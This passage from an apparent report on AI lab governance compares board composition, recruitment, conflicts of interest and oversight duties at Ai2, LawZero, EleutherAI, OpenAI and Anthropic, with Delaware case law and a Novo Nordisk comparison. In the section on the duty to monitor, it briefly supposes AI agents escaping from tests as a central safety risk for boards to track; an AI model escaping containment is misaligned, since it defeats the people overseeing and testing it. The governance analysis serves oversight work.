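| Changes since | Farhadi left in March 2026; Cochran and Hall may have left | Cuéllar joined Anthropic in August 2026; unclear whether he kept his seat | Unknown |

Ai2's row combines two versions of its board page, *Board of Directors* from May 2024 and *About us* from February 2026. A later list from Ai2 does not appear to include Cochran or Hall, both venture investors, but that list may be incomplete. LawZero's row is more certain because LawZero (2026) published full biographies of its six directors in January and listed the same six in March.

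By this rule, seven of the 13 directors at Ai2 and LawZero have business experience, or nine with the two arguable cases. These are Allen, who worked with her brother Paul on business ventures for decades, and Harari, who co-founded a company that campaigns on global problems. Leaving out the two insiders hardly changes the proportion, since six of the remaining 11 directors qualify.

However, OpenAI's board of November 2023 would also pass, since four of its six directors qualify. The investor presumably wanted people who had run something large. Nobody on OpenAI's board met that stricter test, while LawZero has Rose, who was chief executive of the Rolls-Royce Group from 1996 to 2011. Ai2 has Cauce, who was president of the University of Washington, which had 4,300 faculty members and an annual operating budget above $8.25 billion, according to a 2020 profile in GeekWire. Someone who has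 managed a budget that size should recognise an implausible one, even though a university is not a business.

The sample is very small, with thirteen people on two boards, so recoding one director changes the result by eight percentage points. It also favours organisations that can attract executives, since both have famous founders and wealthy backers. Of the two, only LawZero was founded mainly to make AI safe. The table leaves out METR, the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), nonprofits that study or test AI models. The claim is most likely to be true of these groups, so the table refutes it as a general rule but not for safety research nonprofits.

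Small boards can be hard to examine. EleutherAI describes its research, history and 15 full-time and part-time staff in detail on its website but names no directors, so outsiders would have to look for them in a tax return. Analytics India Magazine's *Is EleutherAI Closely Following OpenAI's Route?* lists Stability AI and CoreWeave, both AI businesses, among EleutherAI's early backers. Without the directors' names, a donor or user can't tell whether either company had someone on the board.

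### Recruiting from the founder's circle

A common explanation for the lack of business experience is that founders pick directors from the researchers and donors they already know. EleutherAI's change of leadership fits this explanation. When Connor Leahy, a co-founder, left to run the AI company Conjecture, he wrote on EleutherAI's blog that he was handing full control "to my trusted friends". He was referring to the organisation's leadership, not its board, but a group that fills its top jobs this way will probably fill its board the same way. Leahy joined the new nonprofit's board of advisers, according to The NonProfit Times, so EleutherAI kept some access to a founder who was gaining business experience elsewhere.

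LawZero also drew on its founder's circle for its board. Bengio and Pisano hold two of its six seats. Pisano runs Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded and where LawZero began, and Mila's *Board of Directors* listed both of them as observers in 2024. At Ai2, three of the seven known directors in early 2026 had spent much of their careers at the University of Washington.

Recruiting from a founder's circle produces a board without business experience only if the founder knows few business people. Paul Allen knew many. Hilf has run Vale Group, formerly Vulcan, the company through which Allen originally funded Ai2. Pisano came from Bengio's circle and was once chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil. These boards all have directors with ties to the founder, which is a problem for independence even when the directors have the right skills.

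LawZero recruited its directors with help from Egon Zehnder, an executive search firm, the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits, and the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais. The resulting board included Rose and Eitel. Eitel was a former executive at Microsoft and Nike who had also sat on the board of the internet company Cloudflare. LawZero has not said which directors the advisers found, so it is unclear whether they found either of these two. A group of 15 people may not be able to afford such help.

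### Unpaid seats

Executives can earn a good deal by sitting on the boards of listed companies, often partly in shares. Oren Etzioni, Ai2's first chief executive, told GeekWire in 2020 that its directors were unpaid. LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) describes seats on its advisory council as unpaid but does not state whether directors receive fees.

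Ai2 recruited venture investors and the head of a large university to its board without paying them, and OpenAI did the same with Hoffman and D'Angelo. Rich people can afford to serve unpaid, and a famous founder makes a seat attractive. Smaller organisations probably find it harder to recruit without pay. A mid-career operations manager who could usefully oversee a laboratory of 40 people may not be able to work 150 hours a year unpaid, while a retired chief executive can. Unpaid seats therefore skew the available business experience towards people who are wealthy, retired or busy running something else.

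### Conflicts with the AI industry

The people who know most about running an AI company usually work for one or have a financial stake in one. Hoffman said he left OpenAI's board because of conflicts with his AI investments. A nonprofit that takes such conflicts seriously has to turn away many of the candidates with the most relevant experience.

This explains the shortage of AI business experience better than a shortage of business experience in general. None of LawZero's directors had run an AI company when they joined, but Rose had run a maker of jet engines, which have to be safe before customers will buy them. He advises several energy and engineering firms, none of which obviously competes with LawZero. Ai2 did have a director who had built an AI company. Farhadi co-founded Xnor.ai, which grew out of Ai2 and sold to Apple in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. He was also an insider,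 and left in March 2026 to work on AI for Microsoft.

Directors chosen from outside the AI industry can later join it. Cuéllar was the head of a policy institute when he joined LawZero's board, and by August he was an Anthropic executive. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, his work includes relations with the governments of the many countries where Anthropic is expanding. By then, LawZero was seeking large sums from governments. If he kept his seat, he would have to leave the room for many discussions, including any about Anthropic's models or about governments that both organisations were courting.

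### What funders want

Funders may also prefer directors who care about the mission to directors who have managed a large staff. Fortune (2026) reports that LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation and two funders concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Bengio said that LawZero had chosen its first board members and advisers for their careers but "first and foremost for their deep commitment to humanity".

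That is evidence of a founder's wishes rather than his funders' demands. The clearest case of a funder influencing a safety-minded board is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's executive director. At Ai2, the directors linked to the main funder are among those with business experience. Of the proposed causes of the scarcity of business experience, funder influence has the least evidence.

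### Boards that organisations outgrow

A board of three researchers can supervise ten colleagues well. If the organisation then hires hundreds of people and raises billions, the same board may stay in place, because a self-perpetuating board changes only when its members decide to change it. OpenAI, for example, had about 770 employees and three vacancies on its board by November 2023.

LawZero acted earlier, announcing its new board seven months after it started. It began with about $30 million in donations from backers including Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, and Schmidt Sciences, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, several times the original sum even after currency conversion. Soltys (2026) reports in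 *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and set up a computing partnership in Canada.

LawZero therefore had a former chief executive of a large engineering group on its board before it had to spend government money on that scale. Nobody yet knows whether this has improved its spending. But it is easier to agree on new directors early, when the founder is not yet in dispute with the board and no faction expects to gain or lose a majority from the next appointment. OpenAI's directors reportedly could not agree on new members in 2023 because the appointments could have decided which faction held a majority.

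AI nonprofits do not always grow. EleutherAI remains small, and by early 2023 three groups of researchers had left it to start their own organisations, including Conjecture. It has much less need than LawZero for a director who has run a large company, and an experienced bookkeeper might be more useful to it.

The most convincing of these explanations is that boards fail to renew their membership, though the evidence comes largely from OpenAI. The next most convincing is conflicts of interest, which would explain why directors with experience of AI companies in particular are hard to find. A proper test would compare many boards at the same stage of growth and record everyone each board had approached, including those who declined.

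### Ai2's change of direction

Ai2's board has plenty of business experience, but the organisation can't afford its ambitions. On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that Farhadi was stepping down as chief executive and leaving the board. Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest AI models, on which companies spend billions of dollars a year. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

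The board managed the handover itself well. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, immediately became interim chief executive, as he had in 2022 after Etzioni left. Ai2 had already secured funding for all its planned 2026 programmes. OpenAI's directors had no such plan when they dismissed Altman, but Ai2's directors had a much easier job because their chief executive wanted to leave and had given them months of notice.

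The board was less successful at keeping Ai2's scientists. Later in March, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Ai2's chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and two leading researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi co-led OLMo and was a principal investigator on a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia backed the project. Hilf had said Farhadi's departure would not affect it, and Clark said Ai2 had enough experienced people to continue it.

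Microsoft's part in this shows the problem with directors from the industry. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, sat on Ai2's board in May 2024, though it is unclear whether he was still there in March 2026. A director in his position would know which researchers were restless and which projects were short of money, and his employer would be one of the few companies able to hire all of those researchers.

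People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that funding had also played a part. Ai2 now relies mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen left instructions to set up and that opened publicly in August 2025. The same people said the foundation was replacing its general annual support for Ai2 with grants for particular proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building large open models. The foundation's spokesperson said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that its strategy was still under development. Hilf and Farhadi's talks must have started within a month or two of the foundation's launch, which suggests but does not prove a connection.

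The figures support Hilf. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. For this foundation, that would be roughly $155 million, and it also funds bioscience and environmental work. The Nvidia and National Science Foundation project comes to about $30 million a year. Even if Ai2 had received all the money from both sources, it would have had under $200 million a year to compete with companies spending billions.

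The funder's influence still raises a question about independence. The Allen Institute's *Jody Allen* lists her as chair of the Fund for Science and Technology and a director of Ai2. Under the IRS test, her foundation's funding of Ai2 would not by itself make her dependent on Ai2. But when Ai2's board discusses whether to build large models, one director also leads the organisation that will decide whether to pay for them. If the other directors had all wanted to continue, Allen would not have needed to outvote them, because her foundation could have declined the proposal. Her presence probably kept Ai2 from making plans it could not fund and made it harder for the other directors to argue that the funder was wrong.

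By November, Ai2 was taking on work that fits the new direction. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead. Ai2's stated mission is to build AI that solves the world's biggest problems, and a climate tool serves that mission at least as well as a large language model would.

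Hilf said the board wanted its next chief executive to have scientific depth, experience managing nonprofits and a passion for open science, and admitted that few people have all three. He did not list business experience, perhaps because the board already had it.

### Does business experience help a mission?

Some people think a mission-driven board is better off without many executives, because executives are used to judging success by growth. On this view, a director who has spent 30 years increasing sales will tend, out of habit, to see a delayed product as a failure and a larger organisation as a better one, even if she has no money at stake. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* contrasts LawZero with OpenAI, whose nonprofit board it calls "enterprise-friendly".

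Ai2 is a partial counterexample. Its business-minded board accepted that Ai2 could not keep up with the largest companies, while the scientist who led it left for an organization that could. Executives are used to abandoning projects that cost too much, which researchers may find harder when the project is their life's work. But lack of money left Ai2's directors little choice, so the case does not show what they would have done with a few billion dollars.

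A board can also pursue growth without executives bringing that aim to it. LawZero, whose purpose is safety, listed its board's priorities for 2026 as raising funds, planning its supply of computing power and expanding its global presence. Any board would have to want those things if it believed, as LawZero does, that making AI safe requires building highly capable systems. Replacing Rose with another philosopher or historian would not change this, because the computing power would cost just as much.

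The objection is much stronger against directors who stand to profit from growth than against those who only understand it. A retired engineering executive with no stake in AI can tell a board how manufacturers decide that a product is ready, and gains nothing from an early release. The chief executive of a company that buys or sells AI has similar knowledge, but also has a reason to use it to benefit that company. Critics who speak of "business people" on OpenAI's board often don't distinguish between the two groups.

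Others reply that a mission board does not need executives, because directors can learn what they lack or hire someone who knows it. They can learn to read a budget in a few months, and they can pay a lawyer to explain a contract. LawZero hired some of this expertise when it appointed Sam Ramadori as co-president and executive director. Bengio said Ramadori's experience and leadership skills were "exactly what LawZero needs".

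That works for knowledge but less well for oversight. Ramadori is part of the management that the board supervises, so the directors can't depend on him to tell them when his plans are unrealistic. An outside adviser can tell them, but only if they know enough to ask, and advisers have no vote. Some experience is also hard to replace by hiring advisers or studying, such as having removed a chief executive or told investors that a product would be a year late. OpenAI's directors had advisers in November 2023 and still did not foresee how staff and investors would react. One or two directors with such experience, not necessarily from an AI company, would probably be enough for most boards.

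## What governance practice suggests for boards with a public mission

US charities have long had detailed advice on how to choose directors, replace them and keep them informed. That advice covers most of what went wrong on OpenAI's board in 2023, although it was not written for a charity that controls a very large AI company.

### Legal duties and advice

Independent Sector's *Principles for Good Governance and Ethical Practice* (2026) lists 33 practices for charities and foundations. It calls for at least two thirds of a charity's directors to be independent, while the NYSE asks listed companies for a majority. The charity standard is stricter even though it came from the sector itself. Independent Sector, a coalition of charities and foundations, convened the panel behind the principles after two US senators encouraged it to. Some people wanted tighter government oversight at the time,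 so charities were partly trying to show that they could regulate themselves.

BoardSource, a nonprofit that advises boards, lists its recommendations in *Board Governance Best Practices for Nonprofit Organizations*. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* covers both law and advice. Judges have cited the guide, according to the department's *CARE Community Briefing* (2024), but the guide itself creates no legal rights.

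| Subject | What the law requires | What the guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directors | California lets a charity operate with one | At least five, except in very small organisations |
| Independence | Some states set a minimum | At least two thirds of directors |
| Chair and chief executive | California lets one person be both, if someone else is secretary and treasurer | Different people; BoardSource would also give the chief executive no vote |
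| Conflicts of interest | New York requires a policy; federal law does not | A written policy, yearly disclosure, and leaving the room when a conflict arises |
| Accounts | California requires an audit, and an audit committee if the charity is a corporation, from $2 million of revenue excluding government money | Directors meet the auditors without staff present |
| Staff complaints | Federal and state laws bar some kinds of retaliation | A confidential route to a director or an outsider |

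OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so California's rules on the number of directors and officers do not apply to it. Most of the recommendations are optional everywhere. Independent Sector accepts that not every recommendation will suit every charity, and suggests that boards explain publicly which ones they have chosen not to follow and why.

### The duty to monitor a central risk

Delaware directors have less freedom over whether to monitor the organisation at all. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. Claims that they failed to do so are very hard to win. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored clear warnings. Showing that a reporting system failed is not enough, as Goodwin's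 *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. The company recalled everything, shut its factories for months and needed a rescue that heavily diluted existing shareholders. Inspections had allegedly found increasingly serious problems before the outbreak, but there was no record that the board had discussed them, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court called food safety "mission critical".

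The ruling reversed a dismissal and did not find the directors liable, but it shows that a court may draw inferences from minutes. JD Supra, another legal publisher, concludes that a court may infer a breach if regular board reports contain nothing on a critical compliance issue, especially one involving public health and safety.

The same decision also dealt with director independence (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). The court doubted that one director could fairly judge a claim against the chief executive, because the director owed much of his career to the chief executive's family. That tie would not necessarily have made him fail the IRS and NYSE independence tests.

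These standards probably apply to nonprofit directors too. Foley & Lardner, a US law firm, cites *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court judged nonprofit directors' duties by the standards it had developed for companies. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to listeria is a model that staff can't control. If reports to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee covered product releases but never covered agents escaping from tests, a plaintiff could compare them with Blue Bell's minutes.

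OpenAI's directors would have a reasonable defence. They had set up a safety committee, and a plaintiff would have to show that they acted in bad faith, not just that the committee missed something. A court might also treat the escape as a business risk, because few laws set out how to contain an AI agent during a test, whereas food producers work under detailed safety laws.

Directors can meet the legal minimum with little effort by putting safety incidents on the agenda of every meeting, telling management which incidents to report, and recording what the board decides. These steps would help the board even if its directors weren't worried about being sued.

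### Choosing and replacing directors

BoardSource doubts that a board of fewer than five can have all the abilities it needs. Independent Sector also warns against very large boards, because they may leave the real decisions to a small executive committee. Members of a small board are more likely to take an active part, but they may need outside experts to cover what they don't know.

BoardSource recommends a skills matrix to find such gaps. A board lists the abilities its strategy requires, marks which directors have each one, and recruits directors with the missing ones. An AI developer's matrix might include model evaluation, cybersecurity, finance and experience of replacing a chief executive. The board should also count how many directors have each ability to see where it depends on one person, as OpenAI's board does on Nakasone for cybersecurity.

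BoardSource's *Recommended Governance Practices* (2016) reports that 71% of nonprofit boards had term limits, most commonly two consecutive three-year terms. Such limits remain rare among listed US companies, according to The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025), which also found that director turnover slowed in 2025. The difference makes some sense, since directors on a self-perpetuating board may find it awkward to remove a colleague who has stopped contributing.

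These figures describe what boards do but don't show whether it works. BoardSource makes the same point about its survey, *Leading with Intent*. Independent Sector does not recommend term limits for every charity, because some have found that they lose experienced directors and valuable support when they use them.

Charities that adopt term limits can stagger them. On a board of nine with three-year terms, three terms would end each year, so six experienced directors would always remain. Staggering also slows reform, because replacing a majority by waiting for terms to end would take two years.

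Neither Independent Sector's 33 principles nor BoardSource's list sets a deadline for filling a vacancy. BoardSource expects boards to recruit continuously, and Independent Sector suggests putting possible directors on committees until a seat opens. A charity could write a deadline into its bylaws. If OpenAI's bylaws had set a 180-day limit, the board would have had to fill Hoffman's seat by 5 August 2023, more than three months before it dismissed Altman.

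A deadline for filling a vacant board seat needs a consequence, or divided directors will miss it. If they do, the bylaws could let an outside panel choose from candidates both sides have interviewed. That would have broken the reported stalemate at OpenAI, although it would have given a lot of power to whoever chose the panel. A short deadline can also lead a board to accept a poor candidate, so six months is probably better than two.

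### Conflicts, succession and information

Independent Sector recommends that directors disclose any decision from which they, or someone close to them, could gain or lose money. It also encourages them to disclose interests that others could reasonably see as affecting their judgement. By that standard, D'Angelo should have told OpenAI's board about Poe whether or not Quora had signed a contract with the nonprofit. To decide whether a director in his position should stay, a board also needs a rule agreed in advance, such as requiring a director to leave if he would have to miss more than a few important discussions a year.

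Neither list has a separate item on replacing a chief executive in an emergency, but Independent Sector tells boards to plan for damage to an organisation's people and reputation. California's guide warns directors that they may have to make difficult decisions at short notice in critical situations. A usable plan names an interim chief executive and the people who will speak to staff and funders, and it gives the board access to money and lawyers that management does not control. The directors should review the plan every year, so that a review does not suggest they are about to remove the chief executive.

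A yearly review of the chief executive would also have given OpenAI's directors a safer way to hear complaints. BoardSource suggests including feedback from the leadership team, so Murati and Sutskever could have described their concerns as part of a routine process, and Altman could have answered them. Executives may still hold back if they expect the chief executive to guess who said what. But after two or three years of such reviews, the board would have had less need for secret memos and more evidence to show staff when it acted.

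Independent Sector also advises every board to meet regularly without the chief executive. A regular schedule matters because a one-off private meeting can look like the start of a dismissal.

Boards may hire their own lawyers and consultants. Foley & Lardner argues that even experienced directors face only a few dozen crises or major transactions in a career, while specialist advisers see dozens a year. The point is sound, although a law firm has an obvious interest in making it. A lack of advice does not fully explain OpenAI's failure. The old board did have advisers, although Foley & Lardner thought any consultation had been cursory, and a lawyer who warns directors that staff may revolt still can't make the staff trust them.

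### What research adds

Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012) found in *Nonprofit Boards* that US nonprofits with more programmes had larger boards. Nonprofits with larger boards also spent more on programmes and did better at fundraising, but tied managers' pay less closely to performance. The researchers argue that varied work requires more directors, so the result doesn't mean that adding directors improves a charity. It is also weak evidence about a developer with one main activity that raises most of its money from investors.

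The best-known evidence on independence comes from companies. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) compared the make-up of boards at more than 900 large US companies with the companies' later results. Unprofitable companies tended to appoint more independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did not go on to perform better. This finding is a reason not to treat independence as a substitute for knowledge, but it matters less for a mission board, whose outside directors are there partly to turn down profitable decisions.

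Companies controlled by foundations are a closer comparison. Denmark has many, including the brewer Carlsberg. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) examined more than 100 such Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that profits tended to be higher when the foundation's leadership was more separate from the company's. The paper suggests that this separation helps a foundation's directors judge the company as an owner would, instead of thinking like its managers.

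OpenAI's overlapping boards make it an extreme case by that measure. But profits are weak evidence of whether a foundation protects its mission. Causation could also run the other way, since a foundation may leave a successful company alone and step in when a company struggles.

### Novo Nordisk in 2025

A charitable foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, uses a holding company to control Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. By May 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value in a year as a rival, Eli Lilly, gained ground. The company announced that its chief executive would leave and that Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former Novo Nordisk chief executive, would attend board meetings as an observer.

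In October the company's independent directors and the foundation disagreed over how to change the board. The directors wanted to add some new skills while keeping most of the existing members, but the foundation wanted a bigger and faster change. Helge Lund, the chair, and six other directors announced that they would not stand for re-election. At an extraordinary meeting on 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair.

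The foundation prevailed mainly because it held most of the votes, so the independent directors could argue, delay or resign but could not win. It owned about 28% of the company's capital but had about 77% of the votes, because its unlisted A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public can buy. If A shares are 24% of all shares, they have 240 votes for every 76 that the B shares have, or 76% of the total. The foundation's B shares account for the rest of its 77%.

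The foundation had other advantages besides its votes. Sørensen knew the company, had watched the board at work for months, and was ready to take over. Most of the directors the foundation wanted to replace had no say in its decision, so it was independent enough to disagree with them. A drug company also keeps its patents and factories if angry employees leave. OpenAI's directors had legal authority in 2023 too, but the researchers they depended on could move to Microsoft within days.

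The change had drawbacks. Novo Nordisk lost all but one of its shareholder-elected directors about three months after a new chief executive had started and while it was cutting some 9,000 jobs. The directors elected by employees, who have seats under Danish law, stayed, so the board kept some continuity. Sørensen now led both the foundation and the company it supervises, which reduced the distance between the two that Hansmann and Thomsen had found useful. Other shareholders lost the directors most able to challenge the foundation.

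The OpenAI Foundation has similar legal power over its company's board, but the directors who sit on both boards would have to vote on dismissing themselves. The dispute at Novo Nordisk was also about commercial performance, so it shows that a foundation can take control of a company's board, but not that it would do so when the mission required a large financial sacrifice.

### The cases against a short checklist

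The first two checks below come from Independent Sector. The third applies the idea of a skills matrix. The six-month limit is an example, because the codes don't set one. The OpenAI columns describe the nonprofit's board. "None known" means there is no public evidence either way.

| Check | OpenAI, January 2023 | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI, December 2026 | Anthropic, early October 2026 | Ai2, early March 2026 |
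|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five directors | Yes, 9 | Yes, 6 | Yes, 9 | Yes, 11 | Yes, 6 | Yes, at least 7 |
| At least two thirds outsiders | Only just, 6 of 9 | No, 3 of 6 | Yes, 8 of 9 | Yes, 10 of 11 | Only just, 4 of 6 | Yes, 6 of the 7 known |
| An outsider who specialises in AI or AI policy | Toner, Hurd | Toner | Kolter | Kolter, Christiano | None in AI safety | Lazowska |
| Vacancies filled within six months | Yes, in 2021 | No, one seat empty for nine months | Simo's seat empty | No, eight months or more | One seat empty for five months | None known |
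| A successor ready for the chief executive | None known | No | None known | None known | None known | Yes |
| Staff who work only for the directors | None known | No | None known | None known | None known | None known |

OpenAI's board had exactly enough outsiders to pass the independence check in January 2023. When Hoffman left on 6 February, outsiders fell to five of eight, or 62.5%, too few to pass. The check would therefore have given a warning nine months before the crisis, while the board still had eight members and looked healthy. The size check would have given no warning, because six directors is more than five.

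The checklist makes OpenAI's board in late 2026 look more independent than it may be. Ten of the Foundation's eleven directors are outsiders, but if the business ties of five of them were disqualifying, only five of the eleven (45%) would be independent. Independent Sector asks whether a director receives a material financial benefit from the organisation, so the figure depends on contracts that the public has not seen.

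Under Independent Sector's test, a director should not benefit financially from a charity, even indirectly, so Yasmin Razavi, an investor's representative, might not count as independent. That would leave three of Anthropic's six directors independent. However, Anthropic is a company, not a charity, and an investor's representative is normal on a company's board. Anthropic's trustees, who are not included in the table, might supply the independence its board lacks.

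Ai2 has the best record on succession, though its chief executive left willingly and with months of notice.

The lower rows of the table are the hardest to fill in from public sources, and they cover some of what OpenAI's directors most lacked in November 2023. Outsiders can't see whether a board has a successor in mind or an analyst who reports only to it. Developers could publish much of this information without harm. For example, they could confirm that a succession plan exists without naming anyone in it.

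### Where the recommendations conflict

A board that insists on complete independence may lose the people who understand its business. The three outside directors of OpenAI Group who have no disputed business ties are a former foundation head, a retired general and a lawyer. They could judge whether management was being evasive, but would struggle to assess a technical forecast or the cost of a delay.

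Boards can reduce this conflict by getting expertise from people who don't vote on the decision. A director with a conflicting interest can explain how customers would react, then leave before the others discuss what to do. A board can also consult observers and advisers, as OpenAI Group does by letting Kolter and Christiano attend its board meetings. Both methods still require one or two voting directors who know enough to question what they hear, even if their knowledge is slightly out of date.

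Foley & Lardner instead criticises OpenAI's old board for having no investor representative in 2023, and expected the new board to add some. Such a director would probably have warned the other directors about the share sale and Microsoft. But investors' representatives also have a strong interest in growth, which the board exists partly to restrain. An observer, or a director whose job includes talking to investors, could have issued the same warning without giving investors a vote.

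Regularly replacing directors can deprive a board of institutional memory. Under the common limit of two three-year terms, Altman would have had to leave OpenAI's board in December 2021. D'Angelo, who joined in April 2018, would have left in April 2024, a month after WilmerHale reported. He was then the only outside director who had been on the board before the crisis. A board could allow a short extension of terms after a sudden loss of several members. It should set the conditions beforehand, because directors can always argue that they are indispensable.

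A small board can meet quickly and keep a secret, and each member feels responsible, but it has few directors to spare. Under the two-thirds standard, a board needs two outsiders for every executive. With three executives on its board, OpenAI needed six outsiders, and losing one would have put it below the standard. A board of seven with one executive could lose two outsiders and still have five directors, four of them from outside. Removing executives from the board therefore protects it against departures at least as well as recruiting more outsiders does, without slowing it down.

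BoardSource goes further and advises giving the chief executive no vote. If OpenAI had applied this advice to all three executives on its board in November 2023, two of the three remaining directors could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever. The board could have passed a dismissal more easily, but sustaining it would have been no easier. It would also have been clear from the day Hurd left that OpenAI had only three voting directors.
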